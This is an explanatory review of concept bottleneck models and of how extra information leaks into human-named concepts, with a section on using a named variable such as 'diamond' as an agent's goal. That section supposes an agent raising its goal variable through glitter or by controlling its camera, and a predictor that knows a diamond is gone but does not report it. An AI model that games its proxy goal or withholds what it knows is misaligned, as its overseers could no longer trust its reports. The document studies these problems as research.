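# Concept bottleneck models and the leakage of information through human-named concepts

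## What is a concept bottleneck model, and why attach a goal to a named concept?

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that makes its prediction in two steps. It first estimates a list of properties that people have named, such as whether a bird has black wings, and then computes its answer from those estimates alone. The estimates form one layer of the network, and each number in that layer has a human name. An ordinary image classifier also has layers of numbers between the pixels and the answer, but nobody has given those numbers a meaning.

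Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave the design its name and present form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, but the idea is older. In 2009, Kumar and colleagues recognised faces and Lampert and colleagues identified animals, both by first predicting human-chosen attributes. Neural networks trained to predict the answer directly from the image soon became more accurate than these classifiers. Interest has since returned quickly. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers on the design, including two from 2020 and fifty from 2025.

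Most of this work has a practical aim. Koh and colleagues imagine a radiologist who wants to ask a model that grades arthritis whether it would still predict "severe" without the bone spur. A network with a number for "bone spur" can answer that. A number with a human name also looks like something people could use to specify a goal for an AI system, but that use requires the name to match what the number represents much more closely.

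### From image to concepts to label

In this literature, a concept is a human-named property of an input for which training labels exist. The concept encoder g takes an input x and returns one value per concept. The label predictor f takes those values and returns the final prediction, so the whole model computes f(g(x)). The symbol c denotes the concept labels that people supplied, and ĉ = g(x) denotes the values that the encoder computes, which can differ from c.

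Koh and colleagues used the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), which holds 11,788 photographs of 200 species with annotated attributes and has become the standard test bed. Their encoder was Inception-v3, an existing image network that they trained further on birds. Given a photograph of a crow, it returns 112 values, including one for black wings, one for red wings and others for beak shapes. Their label predictor was a single linear layer. For each species, it multiplies every concept value by a weight and adds the results, then predicts the species with the highest total.

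In their second task, the input is a knee X-ray and the final label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, which radiologists use to rate the severity of osteoarthritis. The ten concepts describe bone spurs, hardened bone and narrowing of the joint space at particular places in the knee. They are graded quantities rather than yes-or-no attributes. The label predictor is a small three-layer network.

Building either model requires only small changes to an existing network. Koh and colleagues resized one layer to have one neuron per concept and added a term to the training loss that pulls each neuron's output towards its concept label. People have to label the concepts for the training images, but not for images given to the finished model.

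The encoder learns from those labels, which are an imperfect record of the properties they name. In CUB, a single crowdworker, not a birdwatcher, marked each attribute, and what one worker called a red belly another called rufous. Koh and colleagues resolved these disagreements by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data were marked as having black wings, every crow got the label "black wings", including a crow whose wings are hidden in the photograph. In the knee data, radiologists had assessed most of the features only in patients who showed clear arthritis in at least one knee at some point, and the researchers filled in a zero for everyone else. A zero for "bone spur" can therefore mean either that a radiologist found none or that no radiologist checked.

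The design also assumes that the label does not depend on the input once the concepts are given, which Knab and colleagues state as a conditional independence. For example, someone who knows all 112 attributes of a bird should learn nothing more about its species from seeing the photograph. A concept set is incomplete when it leaves out something the prediction needs. The model then either predicts worse or gets the missing information through the bottleneck in a form that the concept names do not describe.

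### Three ways to train the two parts

Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes. All three use a label loss $L_Y$, which measures how far the final prediction is from the true label y, and a concept loss $L_{C_j}$, which does the same for concept j. The index i runs over training examples.

Independent training fits the two parts separately, each on true labels:

$$\hat g=\arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\,c_j^{(i)}\big),\qquad \hat f=\arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}),\,y^{(i)}\big)$$

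The label predictor learns to predict species from a table of human-supplied attributes, such as black wings. It receives the encoder's output only after training, when the model is used on new images.

Sequential training fits the encoder in the same way and then fits the label predictor to the encoder's actual output:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat g(x^{(i)})),\,y^{(i)}\big)$$

This lets the label predictor adapt to the encoder's mistakes. If the encoder tends to miss black throats in dim photographs, the label predictor can learn to put less weight on the black-throat value.

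Joint training fits both parts at once on a weighted sum:

$$\hat f,\hat g=\arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\,y^{(i)}\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\,c_j^{(i)}\big)\Big]$$

The weight λ sets how much the concept loss counts relative to the label loss. As λ shrinks to zero, the concept labels stop affecting training and the result is an ordinary classifier. As λ grows without limit, the result approaches the sequential model. Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the best label accuracy among models that still predicted the concepts well, which was 1 for knees and 0.01 for birds. At 0.01, a change to the encoder that raises the summed concept loss by 10 still lowers the total loss if it reduces the label loss by more than 0.1. Independent and sequential training fit the encoder only to the concept labels, while joint training also fits it to the species label,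 which has a large influence when λ is small.

### Hard, soft and logit concepts

Models also differ in the form of the concept value they pass to the label predictor. For a yes-or-no concept, the encoder first produces a logit, an unbounded score that is positive when "yes" is more likely than "no". The sigmoid function, σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)), turns the logit ℓ into a probability, and a threshold at one half turns the probability into 0 or 1.

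Suppose two crows get logits of 2.2 and 4.6 for "black wings". A model with logit concepts passes on those scores. A model with soft concepts passes on the probabilities, 0.90 and 0.99. A model with hard concepts passes on 1 for both, so the difference between the birds is lost. In the bird experiments of Koh and colleagues, the sequential and joint models used logits, while the independent model's label predictor learned from true 0s and 1s.

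A hard model can also be built without thresholding. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) describes one that runs the label predictor on possible patterns of 0s and 1s and averages the results, weighting each pattern by the probability that the encoder gives it. According to Park, the choice between soft and hard values matters because soft values trained end to end can carry information about the label beyond whether the concept is present, while hard values often reduce accuracy.

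### An intervention, step by step

In an intervention, a person sets a concept to its true value and the model recomputes its prediction. Knab and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a living room. The encoder returns 0.6 for brightness, 0.8 for indoor, 0.1 for outdoor and 0.8 for bed, though the room has no bed. Suppose the label predictor scores "bedroom" as twice the bed value plus the indoor value, and "living room" as twice the indoor value plus brightness (these weights are invented). Bedroom gets 2.4 and living room gets 2.2, so the model predicts a bedroom.

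Now a person looks at the photograph, sees no bed and changes the 0.8 to 0.0. The label predictor runs again but the encoder does not, so the other concept values stay the same. The bedroom score falls to 0.8, the living room score stays at 2.2, and the prediction changes to "living room" without retraining.

When concepts are logits, no particular score means "yes", so Koh and colleagues set a corrected concept to the 95th percentile of its training logits for "yes" and the 5th for "no". They also corrected related attributes together, reasoning that someone who can see that a wing is black also knows whether it is red. The corrections came from the dataset's own labels rather than from a birdwatcher or radiologist.

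An intervention works cleanly only if all the information used to predict the label passes through the concepts. Some models deliberately add a side channel, an extra path that carries unnamed information to the label predictor. The edit to "bed" might then have no effect, because the label predictor could still receive whatever in the photograph looked like a bed.

Koh and colleagues stress that an intervention changes a value inside the model, not the world. For example, swelling accompanies arthritis but doesn't cause it, so correcting the model's swelling value improves the predicted grade, but making an actual knee swell would not give anyone arthritis. This is a caution about how to interpret a classifier's results, but for a system that acts on the world, the main worry is that the model's value for a concept can differ from the actual state of what it represents.

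### The diamond maximizer

In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) posed the problem of specifying an agent that would make as much diamond as physically possible, given vast computing power. He used diamond because it has a precise definition: the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is one with six protons in its nucleus. Since the goal is simple and computing power is vast, the remaining difficulty cannot come from the complexity of human values or a lack of computing power.

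Considerable difficulty remains, and *Ontology identification problem*, an article in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, explains why. If programmers wrote the agent's model of the world by hand, it could store every atom as a record with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The programmers could then write the goal in one line, as a count of the type-6 records whose list contains exactly four other type-6 records.

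Capable agents do not come with such a model. Levine (2026) observes in *Math for AI safety* that an AI agent learns its world model during training, rather than having engineers craft it. Some of the learned numbers may well represent diamonds, but they have no label, and Arbital's article says there is no general rule for finding how much diamond an arbitrary successful predictor represents. The programmers can interpret the numbers at the edge of the system, such as its predictions of what its camera will show. But if they define the goal in terms of those predictions, the goal is to get pictures of diamonds, which the agent can do by taking control of what its camera sees.

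This is the problem of ontology identification, which means finding what a goal stated in human terms refers to inside an AI's model of the world. An ontology here is the set of things and states that a model is built from. Carbon atoms are an easy case. Arbital's article argues that if nobody can find diamonds in a learned model, probably nobody can find the more complicated things that people value. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* makes a similar but more general argument that human values are functions of highly abstract variables, so a goal has to refer to concepts inside the world model, not just to sensor readings.

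de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, had already seen both the problem and a complication. Programmers can assign utilities by hand only to the states of a model that they understand, which a learned model need not be. And even a goal that starts out well defined can come loose later. De Blanc's example is an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of holding a region at a certain temperature, which it computes from the motion of atoms. Replace its physics with quantum mechanics, and the new model may contain no atoms for the goal to refer to.

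De Blanc's remedy was a map, φ, from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. The agent evaluates a new state s by U(φ(s)), the old utility of the old state that best corresponds to s. In a test case, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, and then discovers a fifth. An optimisation procedure searches for the closest structural match between the two models and maps the new right end to the old one, so the agent keeps its goal. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and, for large models, computationally intractable.

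### A goal written over a named variable

There are two broad ways to give a goal something to refer to inside a learned model. One is to search for a suitable variable among those the AI has formed by itself. *The Plan*, a research agenda updated in 2025, proposes this approach, which depends on the AI having concepts that people can recognise. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, two agents that make the same predictions can translate their internal variables into each other's.

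The other way is to create the variable on purpose, with a concept bottleneck. The learned model has no labelled place where diamonds are counted, so the developers train it to have one. When Koh and colleagues tried to read the attributes of birds out of an ordinary classifier, they got about 9% of them wrong, against 3% in a bottleneck model. That is some reason to prefer creating the variable to searching for it, at least for birds. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, applied the design to agents that learn by trial and error, and gave goal misalignment as one of their reasons.

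In the simplest form of the proposal, developers reserve one variable in the agent's network, c_diamond, and train it on labelled examples to represent the amount of diamond present. They then write the agent's goal as a utility function of that variable alone, U(c_diamond), which increases with c_diamond. A planner takes the place of a classifier's label predictor. The agent predicts an outcome for each plan, the encoder computes c_diamond for that outcome, and the agent carries out the plan with the highest expected utility. This has the same form as de Blanc's U(φ(s)), with the encoder in place of φ. The encoder uses human labels to learn the translation, whereas de Blanc derived φ from the structure of the two models.

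If the encoder reads camera images, c_diamond is a variable about images, and the problem with the camera returns. The encoder would therefore have to read the agent's internal model of the situation, and the people who label the examples would have to know whether the diamonds were really there. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its trained predictor may contain the information that the diamond is gone even though none of its outputs report it.

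For U(c_diamond) to work as a goal, the variable must track diamonds, keep tracking them while the agent learns and acts, and track nothing else. Mutual information is the usual tool for making such requirements exact. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If A is the result of tossing a fair penny, someone who has not seen the penny has one bit of uncertainty about A, the uncertainty of an even choice between two possibilities. A friend looks at the penny and gives a report, B. If the friend is always right, the report removes all the uncertainty, so the mutual information I(A;B) is one bit. If the friend reports the toss of some other coin, I(A;B) is zero.

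If the friend is right nine times in ten, the answer lies in between. Levine's definition gives the recipe: take the average distance between what one believes after the report and what one believed before, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the distance. A report of "heads" moves the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.9 and that of tails from 0.5 to 0.1, which comes to

$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.53\ \text{bits.}$$

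A report of "tails" gives the same figure, so I(A;B) is about 0.53 bits.

Let D be the actual amount of diamond. To track diamonds, c_diamond needs high mutual information with D, meaning that knowing its value leaves little uncertainty about D. But high mutual information is not enough. A friend who always lies about the penny also conveys one full bit, since the listener can reverse every report. A planner that maximises U(c_diamond) does not make that correction, so c_diamond must also rise when D rises.

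c_diamond must also keep tracking diamonds when the situation changes. This is a separate requirement, because mutual information is defined over a particular range of situations. Developers would check c_diamond on examples held back from training, but Koh and colleagues warn that such a check can mislead even for birds and knees. If the held-back examples share an accidental regularity with the training examples, a model that relies on it will pass. Checking is harder with an agent, because it picks plans for their effect on c_diamond and may well bring about situations unlike any the developers labelled. Its world model may also change, as in de Blanc's example.

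The requirement that the variable track nothing else means that, once D is known, it must carry no information about any other feature of the world Z. This is written I(c_diamond; Z | D) = 0, where the bar means "given". Any good diamond detector will still carry information about jewellers' windows, because diamonds are often found there, and this does no harm. A variable can fail the condition even if it is always right about D. Suppose that the friend always reports the penny correctly, in writing, but uses red ink when a dime tossed at the same time has come up heads and blue ink when it has come up tails. Anyone who checks only the word on the note will find no error, but the note also carries one bit about the dime.

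A learned concept value can also carry extra information, because 0.90 and 0.99 both count as a correct "yes" and the difference between them can depend on something other than the concept. If c_diamond rises with glitter, for example, a planner that maximises U(c_diamond) can raise it by producing glitter. This extra information is called leakage, and it also occurs in image classifiers that have no goals.

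## How does extra information get into a named concept?

Suppose a set of handwritten digits contains no 4s, and a concept encoder estimates whether each digit is a 4. The true concept value is 0 for every image. The encoder outputs 0.02 for even digits and 0.01 for odd ones. Both values round to 0, so the encoder gets the concept right every time. But a label predictor with a threshold of 0.015 can separate the even digits from the odd ones perfectly.

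The true label never varies, so it carries no information about parity. If half of the digits are even, the learned value carries one full bit. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines concepts-task leakage by this comparison:

$$I(\hat C_j;Y)>I(C_j;Y)$$

Here $C_j$ is the true label of concept j, $\hat C_j$ is its learned value and Y is the final label. Interconcept leakage is the same comparison with another concept, $C_k$, in place of Y. It occurs when $I(\hat C_j;C_k)>I(C_j;C_k)$.

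One reason an encoder would output 0.02 and 0.01 in the example, rather than the same number twice, is that the difference can lower the training loss.

### Joint training

When developers train the two parts jointly, the label loss trains the encoder as well as the label predictor. In the digit example, the usual concept loss for an image whose true concept label is 0 is −ln(1 − ĉ). Raising the output for even digits from 0.01 to 0.02 adds about 0.01 to that loss on each even digit, or 0.005 on average over all digits. The label loss can then fall from ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the loss from guessing, to almost 0. The change lowers the total loss unless λ, the weight on the concept loss, is above about 137, far more than Koh and colleagues used.

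A larger λ does not remove the incentive either. The encoder could output 0.0101 and 0.0100 instead, with a hundredth of the penalty, and the label predictor could make up for the smaller gap with a larger weight. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) found that weak concept supervision was one cause of leakage, but leakage never fell to zero as they raised λ.

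A single concept can carry more label information than its name implies. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models on the knee X-ray task with only one of the ten concepts in the bottleneck. They compared these models with a "concept oracle", a label predictor given the true value of the same concept. The joint model beat the oracle, which should not have happened if its concept value had represented only the named concept.

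The joint model predicted the arthritis grade more accurately than the oracle with each of the ten concepts on its own. Its root mean square error ranged from 0.44 to 0.50, depending on the concept, while the oracle's ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. A joint model with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42, so a single number named after one feature of the knee predicted the grade nearly as well as all ten together.

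In that experiment the leak shows up only in the final prediction, but leakage can also make the concepts less accurate. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained a bird encoder with and without the label loss, froze it, and then fitted a linear classifier that predicted the species from the concept values alone. Adding the label loss raised the classifier's accuracy from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

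Margeloiu and colleagues argued that independent and sequential training give the encoder no incentive to carry label information, and judged the errors of those models to be similar to the oracle's. In their results, however, the sequential model had a lower error than the oracle for nine of the ten concepts and the same error for the tenth. An estimate of a concept should not predict the grade better than the concept's true value does, unless the estimate carries extra information.

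### Soft values and distance from the boundary

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that extra information can get into concepts even when the encoder is trained separately. They used a subset of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with equal numbers of even and odd digits and no 4s or 5s. Their two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They trained an encoder on those labels, fixed it, and then trained a second network to predict parity from the encoder's two probabilities.

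Both true labels were 0 for every image, so the second network should have predicted parity correctly about half the time. It got 69% of the test images right, even though the encoder had not been trained on parity.

Mahinpei and colleagues explain the leakage geometrically. A classifier's decision surface is the boundary in the space of possible inputs where its answer changes from "no" to "yes", and the probability it outputs depends on how far an input lies from that boundary. Two images can both be clear cases of "no" but lie at different distances, so they get different probabilities. A soft concept value therefore carries some information about where the image sits among the others. In the digit experiment, the "is a 4" output had a correlation of −0.72 with the first principal component, the direction along which the images vary most, and the "is a 5" output had a correlation of −0.67.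 Position along this direction alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy.

The digit experiment is a slightly odd test of this explanation, because an encoder trained without any 4s has no boundary between 4s and other digits to learn. Its best output is 0 for every image, but a sigmoid approaches 0 without ever reaching it, so the encoder outputs small positive numbers that differ from image to image.

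A second experiment shows the geometry more directly. The inputs are points on a plane, three mutually exclusive concepts divide the points into groups, and the boundary of the final label cuts across the groups. A network predicted the final label with 74.5% accuracy from the true concept labels and 95.9% from the outputs of a separately trained encoder, even though that encoder identified the right concept only 87% of the time. A network without concepts scored 99.3% from the input itself. A plot of the encoder's outputs showed a mildly distorted copy of the original plane, so the label predictor had more or less received the input.

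Those outputs were unbounded. When Mahinpei and colleagues passed them through a sigmoid, the plane became more distorted and accuracy fell to 89.5%. So the amount of leakage depends on engineering choices unrelated to what the concepts mean. The choice of output also matters in the example of the 4s. The probabilities 0.02 and 0.01 differ by only 0.01, but their logits, −3.89 and −4.60, differ by about 70 times as much, which makes the difference much easier for a label predictor to use.

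Parisini and colleagues list over-expressive encodings as one cause of leakage. The clearest case is the concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector rather than a single number. Saralajew and colleagues tested such a model on CUB, using the attributes that crowdworkers had marked for each photograph. A linear classifier predicted the species correctly 52% of the time from the model's single-number concept scores and 69% of the time from the vectors.

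### Concepts that mean nothing

If soft values leak because they record an image's position, then irrelevant or even meaningless concepts should leak too. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with random concepts on images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. They defined each concept by a random flat surface that cut the space of pixel values in two, and labelled each image by the side it fell on. They trained an encoder to predict these labels, predicted the digit's parity from the encoder's probabilities, and compared the result with that of a network given the true binary labels.

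| Number of random concepts | Parity from true 0s and 1s | Parity from soft values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network that received all 784 pixels scored 99%. With 100 meaningless concepts, the soft values had recovered most of that.

Mahinpei and colleagues also read the middle column as a warning that hard concepts carry more information than people intend. They are right, but that problem is separate from leakage as defined here. The true label of a random concept records which side of a cut an image falls on. This is a fact about the image, so the label legitimately carries information about the digit. Leakage is the gap between the two columns, which grows from 3 points to 14.

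Newer models show the same pattern. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) examines bottlenecks that developers add to a trained network by projecting its internal features onto one direction per concept. Even with random directions, accuracy approaches that of the network without a bottleneck as more directions are added. Directions learned from real concepts do only marginally better. The paper also reports that more projections make the original features easier to reconstruct.

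Park also removed all information about the image from the concept labels by shuffling them across the training images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a hard concept bottleneck trained on the shuffled labels had an accuracy of 1%, the same as chance. A label-free model, which takes its concept values from an existing image-and-text network instead of from human labels, reached 65.3%, almost as high as with the real concepts. Its final layer uses continuous values computed from the features of a good image network, and those features identify the class whatever the values are named.

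Leakage affects what people can conclude from a bottleneck model. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease through the concept "increased tremors". The predicted tremor value could be highly informative about the diagnosis even if tremors themselves are not. The value may be informative for the same reason that the predicted value for "is a 4" is informative about parity.

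### Missing concepts

Leakage gets worse when the concept set is incomplete, and Parisini and colleagues name incompleteness as one of its causes. Mahinpei and colleagues built a small task to show this. They drew three numbers, x, y and z, independently from a bell curve centred on zero, and computed seven input features from them, such as sin(x) + x. The three concepts are whether each number is positive, and the label is "yes" if at least two of the numbers are positive.

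Now leave out the concept for z. Half of the time x and y have the same sign, which settles the label. The other half of the time the label depends entirely on z, and a predictor that knows only the two signs has to guess. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed 75%. A stricter summary is the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best possible AUC from the two signs is 0.875. A network trained on the true labels of the two concepts reached both figures. (The paper puts the highest possible accuracy at about 83%, which looks like a slip.)

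A joint bottleneck model with the same two concepts reached an AUC of 0.999. Since everything had to pass through two numbers named after x and y, they must also have carried information about z. Predicting each sign from each number alone confirmed this. The x value predicted the sign of x with an AUC of 0.97, as a good concept should, but it also predicted the sign of z with an AUC of 0.75. The y value gave almost the same results for y and z. Because the three signs are independent, a value that carried only its own concept would have predicted the sign of z no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.5.

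A complete set of concepts reduced leakage but did not eliminate it. In a joint model with all three concepts, the x and y values still predicted the sign of z with AUCs of about 0.65, even though z had its own labelled concept and did not need to be encoded elsewhere. Each value predicted its own concept with an AUC above 0.999, so an ordinary check of concept accuracy would not have revealed the leakage.

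Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept sets are usually incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will need. For example, a model that uses a set of animal concepts without "has scales" will struggle with reptiles. On CUB, models that limit leakage, such as independent ones, lose more accuracy than others as concepts are removed from the training set. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that some leakage is benign and worth keeping.

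Even the full set of 112 CUB concepts appears incomplete. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the attributes that crowdworkers had marked for each photograph, the best one identified the species correctly 37.5% of the time. Bottleneck models commonly exceed 70%, a gap of more than 30 percentage points. Part of this gap may be legitimate, since the crowdworkers made mistakes and a yes-or-no mark discards shades of colour that an encoder can detect. The researchers therefore treat their result as a reference point rather than a ceiling.

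### Two remedies that did not work

Mahinpei and colleagues tried to give the missing concept a place of its own by adding a third, unlabelled number to the bottleneck that lacked z, but training did not reliably put z there. Across repeated runs, the new number predicted the sign of z with an average AUC of 0.4 and a spread of 0.4, and in some runs it carried information about x and y instead. The x and y values still predicted z with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69, only slightly lower than before. The loss does not favour putting z in the unlabelled number as long as the label predictor can get z from somewhere in the bottleneck.

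The other remedy was concept whitening, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2020. It removes the correlations between the dimensions of a network's internal layer, then rotates the layer so that chosen dimensions line up with named concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues applied it to the digits 1 to 6, where the task was to decide whether a digit is less than 4. They aligned one dimension with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2", and left out "is a 3".

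In one reported run, the method's own quality checks came out well, yet a small network that received any single dimension, aligned or not, could identify any of the three concepts with more than 95% accuracy. One reason is that each dimension in an image network is a grid of values. The quality checks reduce this grid to one number, but later layers can use all of it. The other reason is that uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, if a number is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, its correlation with its square is zero, even though it determines the square exactly.

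The leftover information also distorted the model's explanation. "Is a 1" and "is a 2" matter equally for deciding whether a digit is less than 4, but the final layer weighted the first at 0.874 and the second at 0.056.

### A label predictor that is too simple

Information can leak even when the concepts are complete, if the label predictor cannot compute the right function of them. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear predictor, which only weighs and adds, cannot compute this from 0s and 1s. With logits, a jointly trained encoder can do the work for it. These values are invented:

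| Concepts present | Logit for A | Logit for B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Only A | 5 | −0.1 | 4.9 |
| Only B | −0.1 | 5 | 4.9 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Every logit has the correct sign, so both concept predictions are always right. The label predictor adds the two logits and answers "yes" if the sum is above 1, and this answer is also always right. But the logit for A is now 5 when B is absent and 0.1 when B is present, so it also encodes whether B is present, which is interconcept leakage.

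A linear label predictor is popular because people can read its weights. If the true relation between concepts and labels is not linear, joint training may compensate by changing what the concept values mean. Parisini and colleagues call such a predictor a misspecified final head and identify it as another cause of leakage.

### Concept labels that reveal the species

The standard version of CUB gives extra information another way into the concepts. Majority voting gives every bird of a species the same concept labels, so an encoder can get every concept right by recognising the species and reproducing its list of attributes. Saralajew and colleagues found that the voted labels match what crowdworkers marked for the individual photograph only about 82% of the time. An encoder that predicted only what was visible would therefore score about 82% on the standard labels, whereas common models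 score about 95%.

To find out where the species information comes from, Saralajew and colleagues restricted how much of the image each feature could depend on. They trained these encoders on concept labels alone and again fitted a linear classifier to the frozen concept values. With an ordinary network, whose features can depend on most of the image, the classifier identified the species correctly 72% of the time. Its accuracy was 43% with patches of 33 by 33 pixels and 16% with patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Most of the species information in the concept values had come from parts of the image beyond a local patch. Concept accuracy also fell, from 95.8% with the ordinary network to 90.4% with the larger patches and 76.2% with the smaller ones, because some shapes and patterns do not fit in a small square. Changing the network may also have changed more than the patch size.

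### Where the extra information goes

In *Universality and Hidden Information in Concept Bottleneck Models*, published on the forum LessWrong in 2023, a researcher who posts as Hoagy trained bottleneck models on the messier labels of the individual photographs instead of the voted labels. The models started from an image network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Hoagy then measured how often each model classified the species correctly, first with its own concept values and then after a full intervention, which replaces every concept value with one taken from human labels.

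| Training | Own concept values | After full intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | about 70% | about 15% |
| Sequential | about 40% | about 30% |
| Independent | near 0% | about 40–50% |

The joint model scored 30 points higher than the sequential model, using a layer with the same concept names. When human labels replaced the predicted values in that layer, the joint model did worst of the three. Its label predictor had learned to use values that meant something other than the named attributes. The sequential model also lost accuracy with human labels, which fits the finding that separate training does not keep extra information out of a concept. Hoagy attributes the independent model's near-zero score to a different cause, severe overfitting to the training data.

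Hoagy found that, from early in training, the label predictor of one joint model worked almost as well on concept values from another joint model's encoder as on those from its own. The two models had learned to encode both the attributes and the extra information in very similar ways. Hoagy had expected each model to encode the extra information in its own arbitrary way. In that case, training two models and repeatedly swapping their concept values should have stopped any private code from working. When one model was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, the match was weaker but still far above what a sequential model achieves. Swapping worked much less well between models trained with very different weights on the concept loss.

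The codes differed enough that a small network could tell, with 82% to 98% accuracy, which of two encoders had produced a set of concept values. This is a further obstacle to the swapping defence, because a label predictor could also recognise the source and treat each code separately. When Hoagy tried the defence, the models were as faithful to their concepts as ordinary jointly trained models with the same accuracy.

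Freezing the label predictor would not be a sure defence either. A sequential model's label predictor identified species more accurately from a joint encoder's concept values than from its own encoder's, although it had never trained on the joint encoder's values. The joint encoder had apparently changed when each concept turns on, in ways that a label predictor trained on more faithful values could already use.

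Most of the extra information seemed to go into low-entropy concepts, whose labels rarely vary. An attribute that 1% of birds have carries only 0.08 bits, while one that half of them have carries a full bit. Hoagy compared the values from joint and sequential models and found that they differed most on low-entropy concepts, though the strength of this relationship varied a good deal between models. The pattern makes sense because a value that is nearly always close to 0 leaves much of its range unused. The extreme case is the concept "is a 4" in a dataset with no 4s, where the label never varies.

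The runs may be similar because they start from the same pretrained network. In a basic test, two models trained from scratch did not encode the extra information in the same way. But they were also far less accurate than the pretrained models, so Hoagy was cautious about the result and suggested comparing networks with different pretraining instead.

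## How is leakage measured?

Developers usually check a concept encoder by rounding its values to 0 or 1 and counting how often they match human labels on held-out examples. This check cannot detect leakage, because rounding removes the small differences that carry the extra information. Parisini and colleagues showed this with three pairs of models. The models in each pair had almost the same accuracy on concepts and on labels, but they behaved very differently when true concept values replaced the predicted ones.

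The pairs come from three artificial datasets. TabularToy is a version of the three-number task of Mahinpei and colleagues, dSprites consists of small pictures of squares, ellipses and hearts, and 3dshapes consists of rendered scenes with one object. In all three, the true concepts determine the label exactly. The intervention score in the last column is the accuracy of a label predictor trained on true concepts minus the model's accuracy after a full intervention. A score of 0 means that the model, when given the true concepts, is as accurate as that predictor.

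| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | soft, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.000 |
| TabularToy | logit, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 0.301 |
| dSprites | logit, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.000 |
| dSprites | logit, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | soft, λ = 0.1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes | soft, λ = 0.01 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.674 |

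The last model looked perfect on both accuracies, yet its label accuracy fell to about 33% when it received the true concepts. The concept AUC was no more informative, differing by at most 0.003 within each pair. AUC depends on whether "yes" cases score above "no" cases, so differences among the "no" cases, such as 0.02 against 0.01, don't change it as long as every "no" case scores below every "yes" case.

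### Two scores based on mutual information

Parisini and colleagues proposed to measure the extra information directly. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for concept j is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_j=\frac{I(\hat c_j;y)-I(c_j;y)}{H(y)}$$

Here H(y) is the entropy of the label, which is the uncertainty about it, in bits, before seeing any concept. Dividing by H(y) keeps the score from exceeding 1. If the learned value predicts the label worse than the true concept does, the fraction is negative. This indicates poor concept learning rather than leakage, so Parisini and colleagues set the score to 0.

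Suppose the label is a fair coin flip, so H(y) is one bit. The concept is present in one input in a hundred, whatever the label, so I(c;y) is zero. The encoder outputs 0.02 for nine in ten heads and one in ten tails, and 0.01 for the rest. Both values round to 0, meaning the concept is absent, so its concept accuracy is 99%. As in the penny example, knowing the output leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the label. The output carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the label, and CTL is 0.531. An encoder that output 0.01 for every input would have the same concept accuracy and a CTL of 0.

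A model's overall CTL is the average over its concepts, so it can hide a serious leak in one of them. If this model had eleven other concepts that did not leak, its average would be 0.044, even though the leaky concept's value would still predict the label 90% of the time. Scores for individual concepts are more useful for deciding which concepts to trust.

The interconcept leakage score (ICL) compares two concepts with each other. It scales the information that two quantities a and b share by their entropies:

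$$S(a,b)=\frac{I(a;b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}$$

The score for concepts j and k is the amount by which their learned values share more than their true labels do, or 0 if they share less:

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{jk}=\max\big(0,\ S(\hat c_j,\hat c_k)-S(c_j,c_k)\big)$$

The second term allows for real correlations. Birds with black wings often have black tails, so two good concept values should share some information.

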